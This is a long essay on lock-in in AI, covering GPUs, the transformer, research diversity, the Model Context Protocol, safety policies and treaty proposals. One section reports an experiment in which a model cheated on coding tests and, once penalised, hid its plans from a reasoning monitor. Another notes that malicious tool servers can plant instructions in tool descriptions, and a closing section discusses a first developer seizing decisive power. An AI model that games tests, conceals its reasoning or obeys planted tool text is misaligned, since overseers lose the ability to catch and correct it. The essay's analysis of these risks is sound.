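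States can also end lock-in more easily than firms can. ARPA got a whole network to switch to new protocols together by setting a date. But state support does not guarantee success, as the US government found with OSI and the Air Force with molecular electronics. A proper test would have to start from a list of everything governments sponsored, including nearly forgotten projects, and count how many of the resulting designs lasted. Golder and Tellis did something similar for consumer products, but much of the evidence on military projects was secret when the choices were made.

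## Chips, software and model designs in AI research, 2007 to 2026

Most AI research runs on graphics processors, which engineers first developed for video games. Researchers adopted them because they were cheap and fast, then built their software around them. Military orders had helped make early chips cheap, but no government chose graphics processors for AI in the way the US Navy chose the light-water reactor for submarines. Since 2017, researchers have also concentrated on one model design, the transformer, which suits these processors unusually well.

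### From video games to neural networks

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train one, a computer runs examples through it, measures the errors and changes each parameter slightly to reduce them. Most of this work is multiplying large grids of numbers, known as matrices.

An ordinary processor, or CPU, has a few powerful cores that are good at running complicated instructions in order. A graphics processor, or GPU, has hundreds or thousands of simpler cores. To draw a scene in a game, a GPU repeats the same short calculation for millions of points, and none of these calculations depends on the result of another. Matrix multiplication has the same structure, because a processor can work out each number in the result separately.

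In the early 2000s, researchers who wanted to use a GPU for anything other than graphics had to write their calculation as a drawing task. In 2007 the GPU maker Nvidia released CUDA, software that let them write fairly ordinary programs for its processors. CUDA ran on gaming cards that cost a few hundred dollars, so a student could learn it at home.

Hooker (2020) gives an example of how GPUs reduced the hardware needed to train a network. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs. Also in 2012, three researchers at the University of Toronto trained a network on two Nvidia gaming cards in about six days and won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

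Many other groups then took up neural networks, and most of them used CUDA. Nvidia added a library of ready-made neural network routines in 2014, and programmers built popular tools such as PyTorch on it. Each addition made Nvidia's processors more useful to later researchers. AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in graphics, sold chips that could do the same arithmetic but had much less software for AI.

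AI researchers would probably have adopted GPUs even if another company had led the market, since any company's GPUs suit the arithmetic used in neural networks. Being early with good software mattered more for Nvidia's sales than for the adoption of GPUs.

### Why the transformer suited GPUs

Before 2017, most language models were recurrent networks, which read a passage one word at a time and update a running summary. Each update must wait for the previous one to finish, so a passage of 1,000 words takes 1,000 steps in a row, most of them too small to use a GPU's full capacity.

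Eight researchers, most of them at Google, removed this delay in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer. For each word, a transformer calculates three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies each word's query by every word's key to get a score for how relevant one word is to the other. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses them to take an average of the values. If Q, K and V are matrices that hold all the queries, keys and values, and *d* is the length of each key, the whole step is:

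softmax(QKᵀ/√*d*)V

Softmax turns attention scores into weights. The rest of the attention calculation is mainly two large matrix multiplications, and the other parts of the model are mostly matrix multiplications too. During training the whole passage is available from the start, so the processor can work on every word at once.

Large multiplications also help because a GPU can calculate much faster than it can fetch numbers from memory. Multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices takes about 2 billion operations but involves only 3 million numbers, including the result, so there are nearly 700 operations for each number. Adding the same matrices takes only one operation for every three numbers, so the processor spends most of its time waiting for data.

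The transformer does extra work in exchange for this speed, because it compares every word with every other. A passage of 1,000 words needs a million comparisons, and one of 10,000 words needs 100 million. The trade was still worthwhile on 2017 hardware. The original team trained its largest model on eight Nvidia processors in three and a half days, and it translated better than earlier systems that had needed far more computation to train.

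Chip designers then adapted their products to neural networks, and later to the transformer in particular. A post on Computer Architecture Today, a blog for computer engineers, describes modern chips as exceptionally good at heavy matrix multiplication. In 2022 Nvidia gave its new H100 processor a component called the Transformer Engine.

### The hardware lottery

Hooker calls this kind of luck the "hardware lottery". A research idea wins it by suiting the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. She warns that specialised chips make it increasingly expensive to pursue ideas that do not suit them.

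One of her examples is the capsule network, which Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google proposed in 2017. Convolutional networks, the usual image models of the time, slide small filters across a picture. They are good at detecting an eye or a mouth but less good at checking whether the parts of a face are in the right places. A capsule produces a list of numbers that describes a part's presence, position and angle. Each capsule uses this list to predict the position of the whole object, and the network gives more weight to predictions that agree.

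The original capsule network for recognising handwritten digits had 1,152 lower capsules, each of which made a prediction for each of the ten digits. This required 11,520 separate multiplications, each with its own 8-by-16 matrix. The total was only about 1.5 million multiplications of single numbers, very little for a GPU, but they were split into thousands of small pieces. The network then adjusted the weights in three rounds, each of which had to wait for the one before. Hooker reports that such operations run reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and Google's AI chips.

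Capsule networks did well on handwritten digits but less well on more complicated pictures, which may also have contributed to their failure. Further work might have fixed this, but slow training discouraged people from trying. As with the abandoned reactors, there is therefore little evidence of how well the design could have worked.

Hardware can also follow research. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) advises researchers to write algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available, which would give manufacturers a reason to make them. Google did something similar when it designed chips for its own neural networks. A university group with an unproven idea has much less influence over what manufacturers make.

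### Did AI research become narrower?

In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020) tested whether AI was following the path of the light-water reactor, an example they cite from Cowan's work. They used 1.84 million papers posted on the website arXiv up to August 2020. To find the AI papers, they started with about 89,000 in four core categories and added others that used an unusual number of the same terms. They used a statistical model to sort the vocabulary into 750 topics and discarded 193, mostly because they were too general.

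They measured diversity in three ways: by how evenly papers were spread over topics, by how different the topics were from each other, and by a combination of the two. The combined measure is roughly the average distance between the topics of two papers drawn at random. Suppose a field has only two topics, 0.8 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. If each has half the papers, the average is 0.4. If one has 90 per cent of the papers, the average falls to 0.14, even though both topics still exist.

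On measures that accounted for how papers were distributed, the diversity of AI research rose strongly after 2012 and stagnated from 2017. Research had stopped broadening but had not clearly narrowed.

Klinger and colleagues also found that papers involving companies covered a narrower range of topics than the rest. But when they compared 188 organisations and allowed for how much each published, the difference was clear under only one of the three versions of each measure. Some of the narrowest organisations were leading American universities, including MIT and Stanford. Company influence may therefore be only part of the explanation.

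More recent evidence points more clearly to concentration. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the vocabulary of pairs of papers from 2015 to 2025. The average difference between papers fell at a nearly constant rate in computer science but hardly changed in physics and mathematics. They attribute the fall to researchers gathering around generative AI and deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers.

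This decline began when, according to Klinger and colleagues, diversity within AI was still increasing. Both results can be right if AI made up a growing share of computer science, because AI papers could then cover more topics than before while computer science as a whole became more uniform.

At the main AI conferences the change was more sudden. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) examined 80,814 papers from five of them. Up to 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had "language model" among their keywords. In 2025, 3,720 did, though this was still only 19 per cent of that year's 19,800 papers. Work on other methods also continued outside the most prestigious conferences. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) found that papers at two of the five, NeurIPS and ICML, became more like those at a newer conference devoted to deep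 learning, while other machine-learning papers became less like them.

Particular models have not stayed popular for long. *From inference to prediction* (2026) finds that convolutional networks dominated the growth of machine learning in science from 2015 to 2021 and then declined. In language research, Google's BERT was at one point the main model in 61 per cent of the papers that *What We Talk About When We Talk About LMs* (2024) examined, before OpenAI's GPT models displaced it. But BERT and GPT are both transformers, so researchers changed models and kept the same basic design.

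### Rivals and hybrids

Several of the largest developers publish little about their designs, so nobody outside the companies can calculate exactly what share of the leading models are transformers. Google described Gemini 3, released in November 2025, as a transformer. The models that OpenAI and DeepSeek released for anyone to download that year were also transformers. The leading models with published designs at the end of 2025 all seem to have used the transformer's attention step in at least some of their layers.

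The strongest challenge to the transformer has come from state-space models, which keep a running summary of fixed size, much as recurrent networks did. Doubling the length of a text roughly doubles the computation they need, but quadruples the number of comparisons in a transformer. Mamba, the best known of these models, appeared in December 2023. Its two designers wrote special code to make it run fast on GPUs. In 2024 they reorganised most of its calculations as matrix multiplications, which made its central step several times faster.

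A fixed-size summary inevitably loses details that attention can recover from the original words, so many developers combine the two. IBM's Granite 4.0 models of October 2025 include versions with nine Mamba layers for every attention layer. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, released a month earlier, replaced ordinary attention in three-quarters of its layers with a substitute that needs less computation.

The Chinese company MiniMax departed from this course. It released a large hybrid model in early 2025 but returned to full attention for its M2 model that October. Its engineers said the hybrid design, which needs less computation, had done worse on problems that took several steps of reasoning. They also said its software was less mature, which reflects how much others had already built for full attention rather than the quality of the design.

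Diffusion language models start with a passage of blanks or random symbols and fill in or correct many of them in each of several rounds, whereas most language models write one word, or part of a word, at a time. Google showed an experimental diffusion model in May 2025, and a Chinese research model called LLaDA performed about as well as an ordinary model of similar size.

If text diffusion models remain rare, a poor match with the hardware is unlikely to be the main reason. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that they may be losing the hardware lottery because chips favour transformers. That contrast is misleading, since LLaDA, a text diffusion model, uses a transformer to fill in missing words. Diffusion also lets a GPU work on many words of a reply at once, which an ordinary transformer cannot do.

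### Training without Nvidia

The transformer depends much less on Nvidia than the history of CUDA might suggest. Google trains its Gemini models on its own Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). Anthropic uses TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips as well as Nvidia's, and in October 2025 it announced plans to use up to a million TPUs. Huawei reported the same year that it had trained a 135-billion-parameter model on about 8,000 of its own Ascend chips.

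Companies of this size can afford engineers to replace the code that CUDA provides. A small laboratory usually cannot, so it may have to stay with Nvidia even when another chip is cheaper. Nvidia's position could therefore weaken first among its largest customers, but this would not weaken the position of the transformer.

Google's choice of the transformer is also some evidence that the design is good, because Google makes its own chips and could have built them for something else. But the test is imperfect, like the Soviet one for reactors, because Google had been using TPUs since 2015, two years before the transformer, and had designed them for matrix multiplication too.

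### The best design or the best-supported one

A design can last because it is better than its rivals or because everything around it was built to fit it. It is hard to tell which from ordinary comparisons, because they measure how much time or money training takes on existing chips.

Suppose a transformer needs 100 units of calculation to reach a certain standard, and today's chips run it at 40 per cent of their top speed. The job takes 250 units of chip time. A rival design needs only 80 units of calculation, but its operations suit the chips badly and run at 20 per cent of top speed, so it takes 400 units of chip time and would cost a company 60 per cent more. On a chip that ran it at 40 per cent of top speed, the rival would take 200 units and be 20 per cent cheaper than the transformer.

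Researchers can partly correct for this by counting calculations instead of time, but even that comparison favours the established design. Thousands of people have spent years finding the best settings for training transformers, and researchers testing a new design often have to borrow those settings. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (Mabrok, 2026) describes similar habits across the sciences. Reviewers know the established method, students spend years mastering it, and funders want preliminary results, which are easier to produce with familiar tools.

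The record of hybrids suggests that both explanations are partly right. Attention's ability to retrieve exact words seems to be a real advantage, since designers who were free to remove attention usually kept some. But they quickly replaced most of it in some models, which suggests that using it in every layer was partly habit and shows that lock-in to the full transformer is fairly weak. A developer can change most of a model's layers and still use the same chips, training text and programming tools, so switching is much easier than it was for reactor buyers.

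Researchers may also be looking less actively for alternatives to the basic model design. If they treat that design as settled, they will develop fewer alternatives to it. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) finds that between 2020 and 2025 research attention moved from improving model architecture to reasoning and interaction with the world.

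### Safety methods that depend on the design

Safety researchers have to study the models that companies use. Much of their work on what happens inside a model traces how a transformer's attention moves information between words. They would have to adapt these methods for a model with few or no attention layers.

One way of checking AI models for bad intentions depends on how current models solve hard problems. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of steps in sequence before it produces the next word. It handles longer chains of reasoning by writing down intermediate results and reading them back. Developers train models to do this at length, and the written reasoning gives people, or another AI model, a chance to notice bad intentions before the model acts.

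In an experiment that OpenAI reported in March 2025, one model read the reasoning of a second model that was cheating on programming tests. It caught most of the cheating because the second model had often written down its plan. When the researchers then penalised the second model for writing such plans, it kept cheating but mentioned it much less.

This kind of monitoring is possible only while models reason in readable text. Researchers have built experimental models that pass lists of numbers back to themselves instead of words. These lists can carry more information, but people cannot simply read them. If such a model became cheaper or more capable, companies would have a commercial reason to adopt it, and much of the work on reading written reasoning would no longer apply. Hybrid models are a smaller threat to monitoring because they still write out long reasoning as text.

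Monitoring can also weaken without a change in design, because training can make a model's written reasoning shorter, harder to follow or less accurate as an account of what the model is doing. In September 2026 OpenAI reported reduced monitorability, meaning that its models' written reasoning had become a less dependable guide to their behaviour. Safety researchers therefore have an interest in keeping the present design's written reasoning, even if a better-performing alternative appears.

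### Will AI make it easier to switch?

AI systems that write code could make it easier to leave an established design. Much of Nvidia's advantage is software that took skilled programmers years to write, and an AI system might translate it for another chip in far less time. It could also write and test fast code for an unusual model, which might have helped the capsule network.

Companies can equally use this labour to improve what they already have. In May 2025 Google reported that its AlphaEvolve system had sped up an important piece of Gemini's code by 23 per cent and cut the model's training time by 1 per cent. Google benefits from such gains immediately because it already trains Gemini on a huge scale. They also raise the standard a new design has to meet.

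AI systems that propose research ideas seem to stay closer to familiar work than people do. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) compared their ideas with human papers from the same research areas and found that the AI ideas had 7.5 per cent less breadth. Switching language models helped little, because different models tended to explore overlapping parts of each area. A company could instruct its systems to search more widely, so this result reflects current behaviour more than a fixed limit.

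The natural sciences offer a rough parallel. According to the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*, a study of 41.3 million papers found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers. It also found that AI adoption reduced the range of topics studied by 4.63 per cent. Scientists may use AI mostly where data are already plentiful, which would draw them towards established subjects.

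So far there is little sign that language models have sped up the narrowing of computer science. Bekkerman and colleagues find that the decline in diversity has slowed slightly since 2021. But their data end in 2025, when AI systems that could run experiments on their own were still new.

Control over these systems may also matter more as they take over programming. Schieferdecker (2026) argues in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* that using AI to produce software creates new path dependencies, because whoever controls the models and computing facilities gains influence over how others develop software. A firm that used one company's AI to move off Nvidia's software might then find it hard to switch away from that company.

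Even if code were cheap, testing new designs would still be a developer's largest expense. Some designs that work well in small models do worse in large ones, as MiniMax's engineers found, so a developer has to train a large model to learn whether a new design is good enough. This training takes thousands of chips for weeks or months, and nearly all the available chips were made for matrix multiplication.

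## AI companies and governments as standard-setters, 2023 to 2026

Companies can change the rules around a model, such as how it connects to other software and what safety tests it must pass before release, more cheaply than they can change its basic design. Since 2023, two such rules have spread to much of the industry from Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. Anthropic introduced both at times when OpenAI had the most capable model, so a company can set a standard in AI without leading in capability.

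### How the Model Context Protocol works

A language model on its own can only produce text. To look up an order or change a calendar, it needs a program that passes its requests to other software. In early 2024, developers usually wrote a separate connector for each pairing of an AI application with a tool, so ten applications and 1,000 tools could need up to 10,000 connectors. If everyone follows one protocol, each application and each tool implements it once, for a total of 1,010 implementations.

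Anthropic released such a protocol, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in November 2024. The owner of a tool runs a small program called a server, and the AI application contains a program called a client. When the two connect, they agree on a version of the protocol, and the client requests a list of the server's tools. The server sends each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs the tool needs. The application adds this list to the text the model reads. To use a tool, the model writes a request, which the client sends to the server, and the server returns the result for the model to read.

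Ordinary-language descriptions let a model use a tool it wasn't trained on. But a malicious server can hide instructions in a description, and the model may follow them. The first version had no standard way for a remote server to check who was contacting it, so the developers added one in March 2025.

### Why Anthropic's rivals adopted it

OpenAI had tried something similar with ChatGPT plugins, which it introduced in March 2023 and closed about a year later. Anthropic published its protocol for anyone to use, including competitors, and GitHub's *MCP joins the Linux Foundation* attributes the protocol's rapid growth partly to this openness. OpenAI announced support for it in March 2025, and Google followed in April.

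An open protocol suited Anthropic. Claude had far fewer users than ChatGPT, so few toolmakers would have built servers for Claude alone. Marconi, by contrast, could refuse to communicate with rival equipment because he had the largest network. Anthropic also earns its money from models, which become more useful as they gain tools. By 2025 OpenAI could gain access to thousands of existing tools by adopting the protocol, whereas creating a rival one would have meant asking toolmakers to start again.

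Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) announced in December that the company was giving ownership of the protocol to a fund within the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after widely used free software. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block co-founded the fund, called the Agentic AI Foundation (2025). It also took over two smaller projects: Block's goose, a free program for running AI agents, and OpenAI's AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding agents.

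The transfer reassured rivals that Anthropic could not later change the terms to suit itself, but it did not give every user an equal say. The Stack reports that eight companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, each paid $350,000 for influence over the Agentic AI Foundation's strategy, budget and choice of new projects. The foundation has since admitted 97 more members.

By the time Anthropic transferred the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to the Agentic AI Foundation, toolmakers were running more than 10,000 public MCP servers, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic Set to Donate MCP to New Linux Foundation Agentic AI Foundation*. ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all supported the protocol. Developers were downloading its programming kits over 97 million times a month, according to arthurdenture's *Anthropic Donates Model Context Protocol to Agentic AI Foundation Under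 Linux Foundation*. Downloads greatly overstate the number of users, because automated systems often fetch the same kit each time they test a program.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is much easier to leave than TCP/IP, since an application can support another protocol at the same time. An obvious alternative is for the model to write code that calls the tools it needs. Including long lists of tools in the text a model has to process costs money and can worsen its results. In November 2025 Anthropic's engineers described a task in which having the model write code to find and call tools cut that text from 150,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to 2,000. Their method still used MCP servers, but a model that writes code well can often use a tool's ordinary programming interface directly. If that becomes the usual method, the protocol could lose much of its purpose without any rival standard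 replacing it.

### How long a lead lasts

When Anthropic released the protocol, OpenAI's o1-mini led the Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from more than 50 tests. OpenAI's GPT-4 had led for 352 days from its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took first place. They held it for a median of about seven weeks, and the longest held it for 98 days.

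These figures exaggerate how often the leading company changed, because OpenAI's new models often replaced its own earlier ones at the top. On Epoch AI's scores, OpenAI's models led from 10 June 2025 to mid-June 2026, except for 23 days after Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November. But the lead was very narrow. In June 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.29 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.00, and each score had an uncertainty range more than 11 points wide.

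Later results also show the same two companies close together. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs a separate index, found that GPT-6 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.1 at about 40 per cent of the cost per task. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists their successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, as the top two models on Epoch's index in November.

China has followed the United States more closely in AI than the Soviet Union did in nuclear weapons. Epoch AI finds that every model to lead its index since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. The Soviet Union took four years to match the first American atomic bomb.

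Epoch AI earlier estimated that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were an average of three months behind the leading models. Its newer estimate puts the lag since January 2026 at four months, or about 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best of them, from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind on cyber capabilities. The leaders may be pulling away, or the lag may only be longer in cybersecurity than in other subjects. Public tests may also understate the lag, since developers can prepare their models for them.

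Catching up is expensive even when the lag is short. A leading model is soon out of date, but the money and equipment behind it are much harder for a rival to match. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. It also estimates that a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has only 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

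### Safety policies tied to capabilities

In September 2023, while GPT-4 was still far ahead of other models, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy named capabilities that would make a model much more dangerous, such as giving substantial help to someone making a biological weapon, and committed Anthropic to test for them repeatedly as its models grew. If a model had one of these capabilities, the company had to strengthen its safeguards before releasing it, and had to pause training if it could not make the model safe enough.

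OpenAI published its own version in December 2023 and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East promised to publish similar policies. They also agreed not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below their chosen thresholds.

This practice spread without the increasing returns that helped MCP, which becomes more useful to each toolmaker as others adopt it. An AI company that delays a model for safety may lose customers to one that does not. But governments had asked for such policies, and companies probably hoped a voluntary system would head off stricter laws. Companies still had an incentive to abandon their commitments, and in April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

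The policies did affect some releases. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger protections with Claude Opus 4, including filters against questions about biological weapons, because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached a threshold in its policy. OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT agent two months later.

Lawmakers then began to require what the companies had promised. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which they can meet by following a code of practice. California passed SB 53 in September 2025.

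| Rule | Applied from | What a company must do | Must it stop if safeguards fall short? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | Publish a policy with thresholds | Yes | None in law |
| EU code of practice | August 2025 | Give the regulator a policy with levels of risk | Yes, if it has signed the code | Fines under the AI Act |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a policy and follow it | Only if its own policy requires this | Up to $1 million per violation |

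Companies largely choose their own thresholds under all of these rules. Meta declined to sign the European code, which companies may do if they meet the AI Act's requirements another way. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar to the California law.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. Instead, it promised to report regularly on the risks of its models and publish a plan for improving safety.

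Since 2024, the pledge had included an exception that allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. The new version of the policy made competition a general reason to continue.

Anthropic argues that if one careful company stops alone, less careful companies take over the research and the world is no safer. That is a reasonable objection to unilateral pauses. But if every company adopts the same rule, none has to stop in a close race, even if all of them think the risk is too high. The scores above also suggest that the condition for pausing will rarely hold. In June 2026, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could have claimed a significant lead over the other on Epoch AI's index.

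California's law did not prevent this change, because it lets a company rewrite its policy as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law makes it harder for a company to abandon published policies altogether or to ignore its current one, but it does not require the company to keep any particular threshold or a promise to pause. The maximum fine for a violation is also small, about what Anthropic spent on computing every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

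The European code is stricter, because a signatory may continue only if it judges the risks acceptable under criteria it has given the regulator. How much this constrains companies will depend on whether the regulator challenges lenient criteria. In the United States, President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to contest state AI laws in court. The order could not itself repeal those laws, but it made their future less certain.

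The practice of publishing a safety policy is fairly well established, but the company that introduced its most demanding part no longer supports that part.

### American and Chinese plans for the world's AI

The American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for exporting American hardware, models, software, applications and standards to friendly countries so that they would not turn to China. An order signed the same day created a programme in which groups of companies propose complete packages, from chips and data centres to models, security and finished applications. The government can support the sales with loans and guarantees.

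The programme makes the United States a sponsor again, much as it was in 1958, when it offered Europe cheap fuel for reactor types tested in America. A country that buys a whole package may find it hard to replace individual parts, because its staff will have learned one system and its applications will depend on one company's cloud services. The model is likely to be the easiest part to change, because many applications can already switch between models and MCP lets them keep the same tools when they do.

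The plan also encouraged American companies to release open-weight models, which it said could become global standards in some kinds of business and research. Chinese companies have an advantage in open-weight models. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai give away models that are only months behind the best American ones, and a foreign company can run them on its own computers without buying anything from China. China would find it much harder to export whole data centres while its own developers are short of advanced chips.

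Three days after the American plan appeared, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai, possibly to be based there. China's accompanying action plan supported common technical standards, a larger role for the United Nations and more help for developing countries. The American plan called for resisting Chinese influence in international bodies. In September 2025, an American official told the UN that his government rejected centralised international control of AI.

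A new organisation based in Shanghai could give China more say over formal standards and more goodwill among countries with little AI industry of their own. But OSI also had strong official support, and it lost to protocols that people could already use. Chinese models that developers run every day may therefore do more than the organisation to spread Chinese practices.

The American government has preferred voluntary rules at home. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. No court can enforce it. If outside auditors gain real access, they could set a pattern for later law, as the early safety policies did. However, a company that found the auditors inconvenient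 could withdraw.

### Proposals for a treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it excludes national defence and sets no limit on how capable a model may become.

Some researchers want such a limit. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival, published a draft agreement centred on the United States and China. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and put large groups of AI chips under international monitoring. The ban would stop companies from training models like those they already sell. Epoch AI estimates, with low confidence, that training GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations,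 or 66 times the limit. DeepSeek's V4 Pro took nearly ten times the limit.

Supporters argue that computing is the easiest part of AI to control, since only a few companies can make advanced chips and large data centres are hard to hide. But a fixed limit on computation becomes weaker as methods improve. If researchers cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year, after three years a permitted training run could achieve what once took 27 times as much computation. The draft therefore also restricts some research, which would be much harder to verify than the use of chips.

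Less drastic proposals would ban particular uses or AI behaviours. In September 2025 more than 200 public figures, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, called for an agreement on such "red lines" by the end of 2026. Others, including OpenAI's leaders in 2023, have suggested an international inspectorate modelled on the IAEA.

A treaty that gave the first developers of AI a permanent privilege would be hard to write. The Non-Proliferation Treaty defined nuclear-weapon states as those that had exploded a nuclear device before a fixed date, but AI has no comparable single event. A score on an index would be a poor substitute, because developers can dispute the tests and followers reach the same score within months. When the lag is this short, leaders also have less to protect, and followers have more reason to reject a lasting disadvantage.

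### Leung's model of who controls a technology

Leung offers a way to predict how control over a technology like AI will shift. She follows the state, firms and researchers through three phases. In the first, the state funds research whose value is uncertain. In the second, firms see commercial uses and take over most of the funding. In the third, a few firms dominate the market, the public becomes more worried, and the state tries to regain control, often after a widely reported failure or misuse.

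| What matters | State | Firms | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research money | Provides a smaller share | Provide a larger share | Remain dependent on others |
| Ability to innovate | Falls | Rises | Falls |
| Legislation | A stronger tool | A tighter constraint | A tighter constraint |
| Public concern | A growing constraint | A growing constraint | A source of influence throughout |

Two of these actors cooperate when their aims agree and each can supply what the other lacks, but they conflict when their aims differ and one can obstruct the other. For example, a government may want a firm's latest products for its army while trying to stop the firm from selling them abroad.

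Leung based the model on earlier research and what she calls general intuition, then refined it using American cases in aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography. Its good fit with those cases is therefore weak evidence for the model, and the development of AI since 2019, when she finished her work, is a fairer test.

The model is clearly right about money, since private companies now spend far more on AI computing than any university can. Leung also found that a government keeps more control over an industry when it is the main customer. The US government was the main customer for early chips, but AI companies sell mostly to private buyers. This may help explain why the White House relied on a voluntary accord.

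She predicted that the United States would use export controls, and in October 2022 it restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. She also expected the government to struggle to balance security against the cost to American firms, and it has. A January 2025 rule extended controls to the parameters of the most advanced models, but the Trump administration withdrew it in May. In December, Trump said Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chip to China if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue.

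Leung's model fits regulation less well, because it treats government as a single actor. California and New York passed safety laws while the federal government tried to stop states from regulating AI. Companies faced more regulation, as Leung predicted, but much of it came from US states and Europe.

She also predicted that AI companies would split over military work, with well-known companies more likely to refuse it and less visible contractors accepting it. The companies did split, but the division was among the well-known ones. Google dropped its pledge not to build AI weapons in February 2025, and that July the Defense Department offered contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Trump told federal agencies to stop using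 Anthropic's products, and OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within hours.

Leung's forecast that researchers would lose influence is harder to judge. She defines researchers as people at universities and non-profit institutions, but her main examples of their influence are employees of firms. In 2018 more than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone video, and Google let the contract lapse. Similar protests at Amazon and Microsoft failed. Google's change of policy in 2025 suggests that the employees' victory did not last. University researchers have lost ground as she expected, since few can afford to train a leading model. The most sought-after company researchers still have considerable bargaining power because rivals will pay millions of dollars to hire them, but they can use it to raise their pay as easily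 as to change what their employer builds.

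## Whether the first developer of general AI could fix the long-run future

In 2026 the leading AI companies were only weeks or months ahead of their closest rivals, and they could rewrite most of their own safety rules at any time. Some writers expect general AI to be different, arguing that its first developer could gain enough power to impose its values on the world and that those values might then last for millions of years. By comparison, Stephenson's railway gauge, one of the longest-lasting results of an early win, has been in use for about two centuries.

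The argument has four steps. The first developer gains a large lead, the lead gives it power over everyone else, it uses that power to build institutions that serve its values, and the institutions persist. If each step had an 80 per cent chance once the previous ones had happened, the chance of all four would be about 41 per cent. If each had a 50 per cent chance, it would be about 6 per cent.

| Step | What earlier cases can help to judge | What has no precedent |
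|---|---|---|
| A large lead | How quickly rivals copy a new technology | A technology that does its own research |
| Power | How much control a monopoly gives its holder | Workers and soldiers that the leader can copy |
| Institutions | How laws and treaties protect an early winner | Officials built to share the founder's goals |
| Persistence | Why regimes and standards come to an end | Rulers that never die and can return to an earlier state |

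History is much better evidence about the first two steps than about the last two, which depend mainly on machines nobody has built. The last two could also happen without the first two, because several governments could set up such institutions together.

### How AI could speed up AI research

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology or other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. In his account, whether the first developer gains one depends largely on how fast AI improves. If AI went from human ability to far beyond it in a few days, no rival would have time to respond. If that took decades, several developers would probably make the transition at about the same time.

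Very fast progress would probably require AI to do much of the research. A better system helps its developers build the next one sooner, and the next one helps even more. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than people could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

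Good's conclusion may be wrong if each improvement is harder to find than the last. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong the feedback has to be. They measure progress by algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when researchers find a way to train an equally capable model with half the computation. If the number of researchers and chips stays the same, progress keeps accelerating when

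*a* + *b* × *c* > 1

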